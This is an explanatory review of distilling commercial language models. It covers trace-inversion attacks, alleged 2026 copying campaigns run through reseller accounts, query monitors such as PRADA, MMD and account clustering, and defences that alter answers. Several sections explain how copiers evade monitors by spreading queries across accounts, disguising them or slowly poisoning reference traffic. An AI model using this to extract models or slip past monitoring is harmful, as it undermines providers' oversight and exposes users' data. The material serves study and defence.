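After OpenAI released ChatGPT, several groups trained small open models on its answers and said that these models nearly matched it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim by making their own copies. They trained open models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Most of this output was free because users had already posted their conversations online.

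People who compared answers without knowing which model wrote them rated about 70% of the copies' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge, programming and problem solving, the copies did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. The copies had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the starting model also did so 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained copy did so 81% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, whether or not the answers were correct.

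Copying a model on a narrow task worked much better than copying it broadly. On a test of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before any imitation and ChatGPT scored 31. Training on the broad collection of conversations lowered the model's score to 15, while training on about 6,000 questions and answers like those in the test raised it to 27. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that most of a model's knowledge comes from its original training, on perhaps a thousand times more text, and that a little imitation mainly changes how that knowledge is presented. A company with a much stronger underlying model therefore had less to fear from copying than one that had only adapted a public model. They warned that their methods for collecting data were simple and that better ones might change the result.

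### Training on reasoning traces

Those copies learned mostly from finished answers. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) measured what a student model gains from also seeing the reasoning traces, using 10,000 questions and DeepSeek's open model R1. The students were two small open models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B.

On MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, Llama scored 42.1% before any further training, 44.0% after training on R1's answers and 59.6% after training on its traces and answers. On JEEBench, a set of physics, chemistry and mathematics problems, Qwen's score fell from 28.3% to 21.6% with answers alone but rose to 43.7% with traces. The questions were the same each time, so the traces account for the gain. Imitation can evidently transfer some ability when the training data shows how the teacher reached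 its answers. The traces helped less with programming, where Llama's score fell from 13.1% to 9.8%.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether hiding the traces prevents this kind of copying. They targeted OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which returns only answers and summaries. Their method, *trace inversion*, trains one model to write plausible reasoning, then trains another model on that reasoning.

The copier first collects traces and answers to 10,000 questions from a surrogate, an open model whose traces are visible. Another model condenses each trace into a summary that imitates the style of GPT-5.4 mini's summaries. The copier then trains an inversion model, in this case a version of Qwen, to reconstruct the trace t from the question x, the answer y and the summary b. The training loss is −ln p(t | x, y, b), summed over the tokens of the trace as before.

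Next, the copier sends GPT-5.4 mini a different set of 10,000 questions and gives the model's answers and summaries to the inversion model, which writes a full trace for each question. Finally, the copier trains the student on each reconstructed trace followed by GPT-5.4 mini's answer.

Nobody outside OpenAI can check the reconstructions against GPT-5.4 mini's real traces, so Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on R1. They used a weak surrogate, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. The reconstructed traces averaged 4,972 tokens, compared with 6,131 for the real ones, and scored 53 out of 100 for overlap in wording. Qwen without the special training wrote traces of about 980 tokens and scored 35. A trace can be useful without matching the original, as long as it leads to the answer by steps that a student model can learn from.

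These are the students' scores in the attack on GPT-5.4 mini, with the untrained students and the surrogates' own traces for comparison:

| Student's training data | Llama, MATH500 | Qwen, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench | Qwen, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1% | 71.2% | 16.6% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 13.0% | 68.4% | 6.3% | 27.6% |
| Its summaries and answers | 16.4% | 19.8% | 5.5% | 1.6% |
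| Reconstructed traces, R1 as surrogate | 52.4% | 76.0% | 19.9% | 43.7% |
| Reconstructed traces, weak surrogate | 48.3% | 73.2% | 16.8% | 31.6% |
| R1's own traces | 59.6% | 72.2% | 23.8% | 43.7% |
| The weak surrogate's own traces | 48.8% | 63.2% | 11.3% | 19.7% |

The 10,000 queries cost $173.28, not counting the computing needed to train the models. Training on reconstructed traces raised Llama's score on MATH500 by about 10 points, to 52.4%. Zhang and colleagues emphasize the larger gap between that score and the 16.4% Llama scored after training on summaries and answers. That gap overstates the attack's strength, because training on summaries and answers made Llama much worse than it was before training. Llama would have done better with R1's own traces, which are free to copy and require no attack on OpenAI.

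The researchers report a similar baseline problem with Qwen. Training it on R1's answers lowered its MATH500 score from 71.2% to 61.0%. They suspect that Qwen's developers had already tuned it for this test, so almost any further training could harm its performance. A method can then score higher than the alternatives just because it harms performance less.

The most convincing evidence comes from the weak surrogate. Qwen scored 28.3% on JEEBench untrained, 19.7% when trained on the weak surrogate's own traces, and 31.6% when trained on traces that the inversion model reconstructed from GPT-5.4 mini's outputs. The copier had no other strong reasoning model to learn from, so GPT-5.4 mini's outputs must have supplied something useful. Llama's results are less clear, since on MATH500 it did no better with the reconstructed traces than with the weak surrogate's own. Neither student beat its untrained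 score in programming.

Withholding the summaries as well may protect more than Zhang and colleagues suggest. They describe inversion from answers alone as still effective, and it did beat training on the answers. But in the attack on R1 with the weak surrogate, Qwen scored 66.4% on MATH500 and 29.7% on JEEBench without summaries, worse than the untrained model on one test and barely better on the other. With summaries it scored 71.8% and 36.3%, so they seem to help a copier considerably. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports that, after further training that rewarded correct results, a student trained on expanded summaries did about as well as one trained on full traces.

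None of these students came close to its target. GPT-5.4 mini scores 91.4% on MATH500 and 85.1% on JEEBench. In a separate test with R1 as the surrogate, raising the number of queries from 5,000 to 15,000 increased Qwen's MATH500 score from 67.0% to 80.8%, but its JEEBench score only from 38.8% to 44.5%. Zhang and colleagues used at most 25,000 queries, while one public collection of reasoning examples has 1.2 million, so their experiments don't show how closely a copier with a larger budget and a stronger student could match a target.

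## The copying campaigns reported against commercial models

Companies that sell access to language models have accused rivals of copying those models with thousands of times as many queries as Zhang and colleagues used. Most of the accusations concern Chinese developers training on the answers of American models. This practice, called distillation, is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models, according to the Reuters article *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026).

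### The accusations

Two disclosures came out on February 12, 2026. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), one campaign sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts, apparently to copy its ability to reason in languages other than English. Google didn't name a company behind the campaign, but it attributed copying attempts in general to researchers and private firms around the world. It said its systems detected the campaign in real time and protected the model's reasoning traces. According to Asia Times, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek had used distillation to free-ride on American models.

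Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) described over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said all three companies targeted Claude's ability to write code, use software tools and reason through long tasks.

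In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million |
| Zhipu, also known as Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 |

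The other two were MiniMax and SenseTime. The totals count exchanges with Claude, so they show how much the companies used it but not how much of its output they trained on. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected, and Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed their own customers' requests to Claude.

Anthropic had earlier given a much smaller number for Alibaba. In a June 10 letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, it reported more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. Freifeld (2026) described the letter for Reuters in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. The two periods overlap from May 1 to June 5, so adding the figures would count some exchanges twice.

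If Anthropic counted the same way both times, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges took place in the eight weeks after June 5. That is about 2.2 million a day, up from 640,000 a day in the period covered by the letter. This is possible because Anthropic reported a peak of nearly 3 million a day. Anthropic may also have traced more of the May traffic to Alibaba after it wrote the letter. In September it did not mention the earlier figure, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

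### How ordinary each account can look

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It says the companies mostly reached Claude through resellers, which run large numbers of accounts under false identities and pass customers' requests through them. Uren points out in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026) that these resellers also serve Chinese professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, at 70% to 90% below the official price. One network that Anthropic found in February was running more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed copying requests with unrelated ones.

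When a campaign uses this many accounts, each one can look unremarkable. Dividing Anthropic's figures gives these averages:

| Activity | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, as described in the June letter | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | 857 |
| Moonshot, forwarding customers' requests | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |
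| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 13 |

One person could easily send 26 requests in an afternoon. An account that sends 857 a day averages one every 100 seconds around the clock, which is too many for someone typing but normal for a business that has built Claude into an app.

These averages assume that every account stayed open for the whole period. If Anthropic closed each of the 25,000 accounts after five days, each would have averaged 230 a day while open. Even that rate would not stand out among business customers, so Anthropic looks for patterns across many accounts.

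### The strength of the evidence

Anthropic based its February attributions on network addresses, data attached to the requests, and reports from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. It said it traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched data from the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

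These details are specific, and coincidence is unlikely to explain them all. But the logs behind them are private, so readers have to trust Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. Anthropic also supports US limits on chip exports to China and argues that copying strengthens the case for them. Shared resellers make it harder to tell which company sent a request. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

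The US government has made similar accusations. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

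Part of the advisory's account of DeepSeek can't be right as written. The agencies say DeepSeek copied twelve models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, so the original versions could not have been trained on outputs from either. The agencies may have meant DeepSeek's later updates to V3 and R1, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period the agencies give.

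The section on Moonshot also has problems. The agencies list gpt-oss-20b among the models it copied, although OpenAI had published that model's parameters for anyone to download. They also write that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. But in its own report that month, Anthropic said the campaigns targeted its Opus models, and the only company it described targeting Fable was Zhipu. These discrepancies make the advisory an unreliable guide to which models were used to train which others, though they don't show that the copying never happened.

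### Other people's conversations

Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that copying attacks do not typically put average users at risk. Anthropic's September allegations suggest that they can, because some of the companies allegedly used their customers' conversations as queries.

According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. It did this with almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. An engineer working for a large Chinese state-owned company revealed internal code and working passwords this way. Another user, probably connected to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of a person they were tracking, who had not chosen to use any AI service.

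Anthropic says DeepSeek did the same with selected customers who were using outside programming tools. The forwarded material included one technology company's internal plans and working credentials for a Russian government database. Xiaomi allegedly answered its customers with its own model, then sent their saved conversations to Claude to make training data. Those conversations contained names, contact details and company information from hundreds of users, who wrote in at least a dozen languages. Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers, and thinks DeepSeek's customers were probably unaware.

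Some resellers also keep their customers' conversations and sell them. Uren explains that this income helps them charge so little. SenseTime allegedly bought such conversations, and Anthropic believes MiniMax set up its own reseller, through a shell company, to collect them. People who use Claude through a reseller may therefore be supplying training data to a company they have never dealt with.

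If these allegations are true, the customers' provider disclosed their data to Anthropic, and Anthropic's investigators evidently examined some of it, since they described it in a public report.

### Replies from the accused

Alibaba did not immediately reply to Reuters about the June letter, nor did Moonshot or Z.ai about later reports. In April, a White House memo accused entities based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

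Chinese officials responded more mildly in private. When US officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, the Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard way to develop AI. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments, a US official told Reuters.

Critics also accuse Washington of a double standard. Asia Times points to Thinking Machines Lab, an American company that used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to help train its Inkling model. Moonshot publishes the parameters of its Kimi models for others to build on, while Anthropic and OpenAI keep those of their leading commercial models secret, which weakens the comparison. Still, the example shows that the objection has to rest on the lack of permission, the false accounts or the treatment of customers' data, rather than on distillation itself.

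### How much the copying contributed

Nobody has publicly measured how much of the Chinese models' ability came from copying. The three US agencies call copying the core of the companies' strategy. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Anthropic wrote in February that the companies' progress depended on it "in significant part". Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

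Training the same model with and without the copied answers would directly measure their effect, but only the accused companies have the data to do that. Anthropic says it found significant gains in its own experiments using fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it published no scores with that statement.

The number of exchanges is a poor substitute for such a test. One public collection of reasoning examples is eight times as large as the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February, so those exchanges seem unlikely to explain much of DeepSeek's success. But Zhang and colleagues made a small model much better at competition mathematics using DeepSeek's reasoning traces for only 10,000 questions. A model that is already strong might gain much less, or gain in ways that matter more.

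Published research shows that the practice is common, but not how much it contributed to the leading models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. They warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models.

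In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested that the abilities of distilled models might not last as American companies got better at blocking the copying, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

Reuters found some support for this in November, in a story that appeared in The Business Times (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but missed the date, and a person familiar with the matter partly blamed stronger safeguards against distillation. Another source said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, and that it had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead (Constantin, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, 2026).

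A slowdown in development when copying gets harder would suggest that copying had helped, but the evidence comes from a few anonymous people, and the delay has other possible causes. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind Z.ai's latest release, and a project of that size could easily run late. Moonshot also expects the gap between its major releases to double, from six months to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas computing. That forecast is about new US chip rules, so it isn't evidence of how much copied answers help.

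Moonshot's switch to Google and Meta also suggests that a developer who can't copy one model may copy another. Anthropic had seen Zhipu do this. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and moved to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model.

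## Detecting copying from the pattern of queries

A careful copier can hide the technical links that helped Anthropic trace accounts to particular companies, leaving the provider with only the queries as evidence. Copying a model takes many queries, and the copier chooses them to train a student model, so as a group they may differ from ordinary customers' queries.

A monitor computes a number from recent queries that should be unusual when someone is copying the model, and raises an alarm if the number crosses a threshold. The provider sets the threshold using past traffic. The *false-alarm rate* is how often the alarm goes off when nobody is copying, and lowering it usually means missing more copiers.

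### One account at a time

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) examines each customer's queries separately. Many attacks on image classifiers at the time started with a few real pictures and made thousands more by altering them in fixed steps. For each new picture, PRADA measures the distance to the most similar earlier picture that came from the same customer and got the same label. An honest customer's distances roughly follow a bell curve, but a copier who alters every picture by the same amount keeps producing the same distance, which creates a spike. After 100 queries, PRADA begins testing how well the distances fit a bell curve and raises an alarm if they fit poorly.

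On a model that reads handwritten digits, PRADA detected two attacks after 120 to 140 queries, with no false alarms on simulated honest customers. Both attacks began with 100 ordinary pictures. In the stronger attack, a copy trained on those 100 pictures alone already scored 83% for agreement with the target, compared with 98% after 102,400 queries. Even an early alarm can therefore come too late. On a model that reads traffic signs, the setting that caught every attack also raised many false alarms on series of photographs taken while approaching a single sign. A self-driving car might well send such a series.

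PRADA has little to detect when the copier sends only natural images, as Orekondy and colleagues did. *D-ADD* (2025) found PRADA unsuitable for detecting this kind of copying.

A copier can also hide altered pictures among dummy queries, but Juuti and colleagues estimated that disguising 1,600 attack queries on the digit model would take 14,274 extra ones. Spreading the attack over more accounts requires no dummy queries. If 17 accounts shared the 1,600 queries, each would send about 94, too few for PRADA to begin its test. The researchers acknowledged that enough accounts would defeat their method, and the campaigns reported in 2026 used thousands.

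### Testing all the traffic together

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, avoided this problem by pooling queries from many accounts. Their test takes a window of 1,500 queries, converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares the window with past traffic. The comparison uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

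MMD² = average similarity within the window + average similarity within past traffic − 2 × average similarity between the two

Suppose half of all past questions were about cooking and half about mathematics, and two questions have a similarity of 1 if they share a topic and 0 if they don't. The average similarity within past traffic is 0.5. If a window contains only a copier's mathematics questions, MMD² is 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5. If the copier sends 10% of the window and the rest matches past traffic, mathematics makes up 55% of the window and MMD² is 0.505 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.005. MMD² is 100 times smaller because it is proportional to the square of the copier's share.

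In tests on 14 pairs of attacks and honest traffic, the method detected every window in which the copier sent at least 25% of the queries. It detected 93.7% of windows when the copier's share was 10% and 59% when it was 5%, with false alarms on 0.3% of honest windows. PRADA in its original form, when tested on text, raised alarms on 51.6% of honest customers and 49.0% of attackers, so it was useless for telling them apart.

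An alarm from the MMD test applies to a whole window and doesn't identify the copier's accounts. The honest queries in each test came from the same collection Liu and colleagues had used to set the threshold, but real customers' interests change. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, ran the same kind of test on real conversations with a target false-alarm rate of 1%, and the actual rate was 11.6%.

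### Finding accounts that move together

Khilar's own monitor looks for groups of accounts with the same unusual interests. Khilar used data from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and treated each scrambled internet address as an account. The simulated campaigns used 50 accounts, which together sent about 1,640 questions a week, with each account sending about as many as an ordinary user. Simple campaigns took their questions from a public set of mathematics problems, and disguised ones mixed in an equal number of real users' messages.

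The monitor builds a profile of the topics each account asks about and measures how it deviates from the previous four weeks of traffic. Imagine that a deviation has only two parts, extra interest in mathematics and extra interest in chemistry. A copier's account might be at (10, 0). Mixing in ordinary messages reduces that to (5, 0), while an honest chemistry student is at (0, 20). A method that gives more weight to larger deviations will pick out the student. Khilar's remedy, *hollowing*, ignores size and compares only directions:

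similarity of accounts a and b = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of the matching parts of a and b, and |a| is the length of a. Two disguised copiers have a similarity of 25 / (5 × 5) = 1, and each has a similarity of 0 with the student. The monitor selects the group that most strongly shares a direction and compares that group's score with those from past weeks.

Khilar designed the monitor using about a million messages from 56 weeks, then ran the finished version once on 17 later weeks. This separation matters because repeated adjustments can fit a monitor to the quirks of the weeks used to design it. The table shows how often three versions detected each type of activity in the later weeks:

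| Activity | Size and direction | Direction only | Direction only, up to 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple campaign | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Disguised campaign | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Campaign designed to be hardest to detect | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Honest benchmark test from 10 accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Honest benchmark test from 3 accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |

False-alarm rates were about 1.9%, nearly twice the target. The direction-only version detected disguised campaigns in 50% to 57% of weeks across three variations, and in 96% when Khilar included more of each week's accounts. Monitors that judged accounts one at a time had caught almost nothing in the earlier weeks.

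These results are encouraging, but the campaigns made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each test. When copiers were at most 2.5% of accounts, Khilar found no detector that caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms low. The campaign's accounts still stood out when Khilar scored them directly, but larger populations contained honest groups that stood out more, and the monitor selected those instead. Even if all 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February report had belonged to one campaign, they would have exceeded 2.5% only on a service with fewer than 960,000 active accounts.

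A patient copier can also corrupt the record of normal traffic. When a copying campaign grew slowly over the eight weeks before a test, the direction-only version's detection rate fell from 98% to 32%. Liu and colleagues found a similar weakness when a copier's queries made up 5% of the reference traffic, which was assumed to be honest. False alarms rose to 62.7%, and the test detected only 0.3% of windows with a 5% copier share because those windows now looked normal.

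Monitoring works better when the provider already knows some of the accounts. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar could recover nearly all the rest by comparing directions, though this assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size. Khilar's *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) also starts from known accounts, but uses only the times at which requests start and finish. If eight copies of a program share 40 accounts, at most eight accounts are busy at once, and when one goes idle another soon starts. Independent customers don't take turns like this. Given a fifth of a campaign's accounts and 20 minutes of traffic, the method ranked a random remaining account above a random unrelated one 92% to 100% of the time. A company that spreads its work over several accounts produces the same pattern, so timing can show that accounts are connected but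 not that anyone is copying.

### What a hidden copier gives up

Avoiding detection may leave a copier with less useful training data. To measure the loss, Khilar trained a small student model, SmolLM2-360M, on 3,000 questions and answers from each type of campaign. Before this training, the student solved 3.5% of a set of school mathematics problems.

| Campaign | Gain in percentage points | Share of the simple campaign's gain |
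|---|---|---|
| Simple | 10.4 | 100% |
| Disguised with ordinary messages | 7.6 | 73% |
| AI-written questions selected to resemble users' messages | 4.4 | 42% |
| Real messages, designed to be hardest to detect | 2.2 | 21% |

Only the last two evaded every detector, so undetected campaigns kept at most 42% of the gain. These campaigns lacked enough questions that were both useful and convincing. Khilar had a language model rewrite 5,000 mathematics problems in the style of real users, but only 7.9% passed as genuine.

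The 42% figure comes from one very small student, SmolLM2, with two training runs and a gain of about 18 problems out of 400. The answers came from existing datasets instead of a live target. Disguising the queries did not reduce the gain when the student already had the skill. Another small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, gained 9.8 points from 100 mathematics questions and no more from 900, and it did as well with disguised campaigns. The companies accused of copying Claude already have strong models, so disguise may reduce their gains much less than it reduced SmolLM2's.

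### Limits that better monitors can't remove

Some of these difficulties would remain however well a provider designed its monitor. Suppose a group of students doing the same homework sends queries with exactly the same distribution as a campaign's. Any test that reacts to the campaign reacts just as often to the students, and those alarms are false. If such a group appears in a fraction π of weeks and the overall false-alarm rate is at most α, then:

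π × probability of detecting the campaign ≤ α

If the false-alarm rate is 1% and a similar group appears in one week out of five, the provider can detect the campaign at most 5% of the time. A company that forwards its own customers' requests, as Anthropic says Moonshot did, might come close to this situation without having to disguise its queries. Khilar did not simulate such a campaign.

If the campaign differs even slightly from honest traffic, the provider can accumulate evidence. Each week it divides the probability of the monitor's score if there is a campaign by its probability if there isn't, and multiplies the result by those from earlier weeks. It raises an alarm when the product reaches 1/α, which is 100 for a false-alarm rate of 1%. During a campaign, the logarithm of the weekly ratio averages D, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, so the number of weeks needed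 is about:

ln(1/α) / D

The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so with D = 0.5 detection takes about 9 weeks. A disguise that halves D doubles the wait to 18 weeks. The formula assumes that the campaign continues, that the weeks are independent and that the provider knows both distributions. Nine weeks could easily be too long, since Anthropic's September figures for DeepSeek, Zhipu and Xiaomi cover periods of only 14 to 20 days.

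Karchmer (2023), in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, proved that for models that a reasonably small decision tree can represent, no efficient defence that only observes queries can both let honest customers use the model freely (completeness) and catch and stop copiers (soundness). The proof assumes that the Learning Parity with Noise problem is hard. This limit can apply even when a copier's queries differ from honest ones.

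In the problem of learning parity with noise, someone chooses secret positions in a long string of 0s and 1s. For each of many random strings, they report whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd or even, but some reports are wrong. Cryptographers believe that finding the positions from these reports takes an impractical amount of computing.

The proof uses an idea from *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021). A covert learner chooses queries that let it learn the model but that nobody with realistic computing power can tell apart from random examples. A monitor that allows honest customers to send random examples therefore has to allow the covert learner too. The theorem rules out a general guarantee for these models. It doesn't provide a way to copy a commercial language model covertly, and monitors can still catch copiers who don't disguise their queries.

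### The cost to honest users

Customers often test a model by sending it a standard set of questions, which can look just like copying to a monitor. In Khilar's 17 later weeks, honest tests run from ten accounts set off alarms about as often as simple copying campaigns did. The monitor detects that a group has an unusual shared interest but can't determine the reason for it.

Even a low false-positive rate can affect many honest accounts on a large service. Khilar estimated that the version that checks up to 20 groups would flag about 160 honest accounts a week out of 100,000. If it also found all 50 accounts in a campaign, about three-quarters of the accounts it flagged would be honest. In a statement Khilar quotes, Anthropic said its classifiers often ban copying accounts within two hours, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate is the share of honest accounts banned, a service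 with a million honest accounts could still wrongly ban almost 1,000 of them. Providers haven't published how these classifiers work, so outsiders can't check the figure.

Before banning anyone, a provider could slow flagged accounts at random times and watch whether their work moves to other accounts. In Khilar's simulations, this test detected every campaign that moved its work, but in 82% to 98% of runs it also wrongly implicated an honest team that shared a queue of tasks. The test also slows the service for any honest customer in the flagged group.

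Monitoring also makes it harder to use a model anonymously. Because queries alone are weak evidence, providers rely on payment, network and device data, which can identify people. With the timing method, providers can connect accounts without reading the queries, which could expose links that an organization has good reason to hide, such as those between accounts it keeps separate for confidential work.

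Finally, a provider that monitors queries has a reason to keep them. *PRADA* estimates that storing enough of them takes 1 to 30 megabytes per customer. Khilar's monitor needs at least eight weeks of past data to set its thresholds, and Khilar advises providers to keep older reference data to guard against campaigns that grow slowly. A provider could delete the text and keep only topic profiles, but a profile still shows what someone has been asking about. Stored text is riskier because it can leak, and it may describe people who never used the service, such as the person in the surveillance footage that Moonshot allegedly forwarded to Claude.

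## Changing the answers to weaken or mark copies

A provider that can't tell copiers from customers can still change the answers it sends to everyone. It can make them less useful for training, so that a model trained on them performs poorly, or it can hide a mark in them and later look for that mark in a rival's model. Either approach can make the service worse for honest customers, because they get the same altered answers.

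### Sending less information

The simplest change is to send less detail. If the hospital rounds its probabilities to the nearest 10%, Patient A's 70.5%, 26.0% and 3.5% become 70%, 30% and 0%. Rounding gives both a student model and the doctor less information about how the illnesses compare. The label is still "cold", so rounding does nothing against a copier who trains only on labels. Copies trained this way can still do well, as Krishna and colleagues' copies of text classifiers did.

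The provider of a language model can instead hide the reasoning trace and show only a summary. Customers then can't check how the model reached its answer, and copiers can still rebuild useful traces from the summaries. However, according to *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, summaries can protect privacy by keeping a model from revealing passwords and access keys it has memorized.

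### Choosing tokens that harm the student

In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) proposed showing the trace but changing how the target picks each token. The provider doesn't know which student a copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in, called a proxy student. Let ℓ(θ) be the proxy's loss on a task such as mathematics, where θ stands for its parameters. One step of training on a token x changes the parameters to θ⁺, so the harm from that token is:

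Δ(x) = ℓ(θ⁺) − ℓ(θ)

The target then picks each token with a probability proportional to:

exp(log p(x) / τ + λΔ(x))

Here p(x) is the target's usual probability for the token, τ is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the next word could be "so", with a probability of 60% and a harm of −1, or "then", with a probability of 40% and a harm of 1. With τ = 1 and λ = 0.5, the probabilities become 36% and 64%. Either word may suit the reader, but the target is now more likely to produce "then", which is worse for the student.

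Calculating Δ directly would take a separate training step for every token in the vocabulary. Savani and colleagues avoid this by keeping two versions of the proxy, the original and one with its parameters nudged in the direction that raises its loss. If the nudged version gives a token a higher probability than the original does, training on that token should push a student in the same direction. The difference between the two log-probabilities, divided by the size of the nudge, estimates the harm up to a constant factor.

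They tested the method on a model with 7 billion parameters, using different small models as the proxy and the student. The method could reduce the student's accuracy below its untrained level while the target still solved 70% of a set of school mathematics problems. Raising the temperature, a cruder way to spoil the traces, did this only after the target's accuracy had fallen to 20%. Even 70% is a large drop for the target, which scored 87% without any defence in a later test.

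Readers would also notice the change. In one trace, produced at a setting that left the target about 71% accurate, the model answers a question about a painter's sales by repeating the word "fiber" and refusing to help before giving the correct total. Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, show other traces that contain random tokens or repeat a single character. Their own method alters the sentences where the model backtracks. Altering random sentences instead had much less effect on the student.

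### Retraining the target or rewriting its traces

Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, build the defence into the target by retraining its last layer. Their training objective amounts to minimizing:

ordinary loss − λ × difference between the target's and the proxy students' probabilities

The second term applies only to reasoning tokens, so the target learns to produce reasoning to which a smaller model would assign low probability, while still giving correct answers. Once the provider has retrained the layer, answering each query takes no more computation than before.

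The retrained target gained 1.5 percentage points on school mathematics and lost 2.4 on a science test. Two kinds of student model trained on its answers scored 9 to 39 points lower than the comparison students across four tests. Li and colleagues say in one place that the comparison students were trained on the original target's answers and in another that they were not, so it is unclear whether a copier would still benefit from training on the retrained target's answers. A setting about three times as strong reduced the scores of both target and student to almost zero.

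Honest users get reasoning with more expressions of doubt and more redundant checks, which takes longer to read and costs more if the provider charges by the token. In one failure that Li and colleagues call rare, the target model mixed languages and inserted meaningless words before reaching the right answer.

In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) had a second language model rewrite each of the target's traces, without changing the target itself. They searched for instructions that made the rewritten traces as unhelpful as possible to proxy students while preserving the final answer. Students trained on these traces scored below 20% on two mathematics tests, and the defence cut student accuracy by as much as 61.3%.

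Ma and colleagues also report that rewriting improved the target's accuracy, by about 3% on one test and 22% on the other. The rewriting model did this by correcting the target's mistakes. It had about 120 billion parameters and the target had 7 billion, so a company protecting its best model is unlikely to see the same gain. The company would also have to pay for a second model to process every answer, and its customers would read explanations written to be hard to learn from.

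### Copiers who adapt

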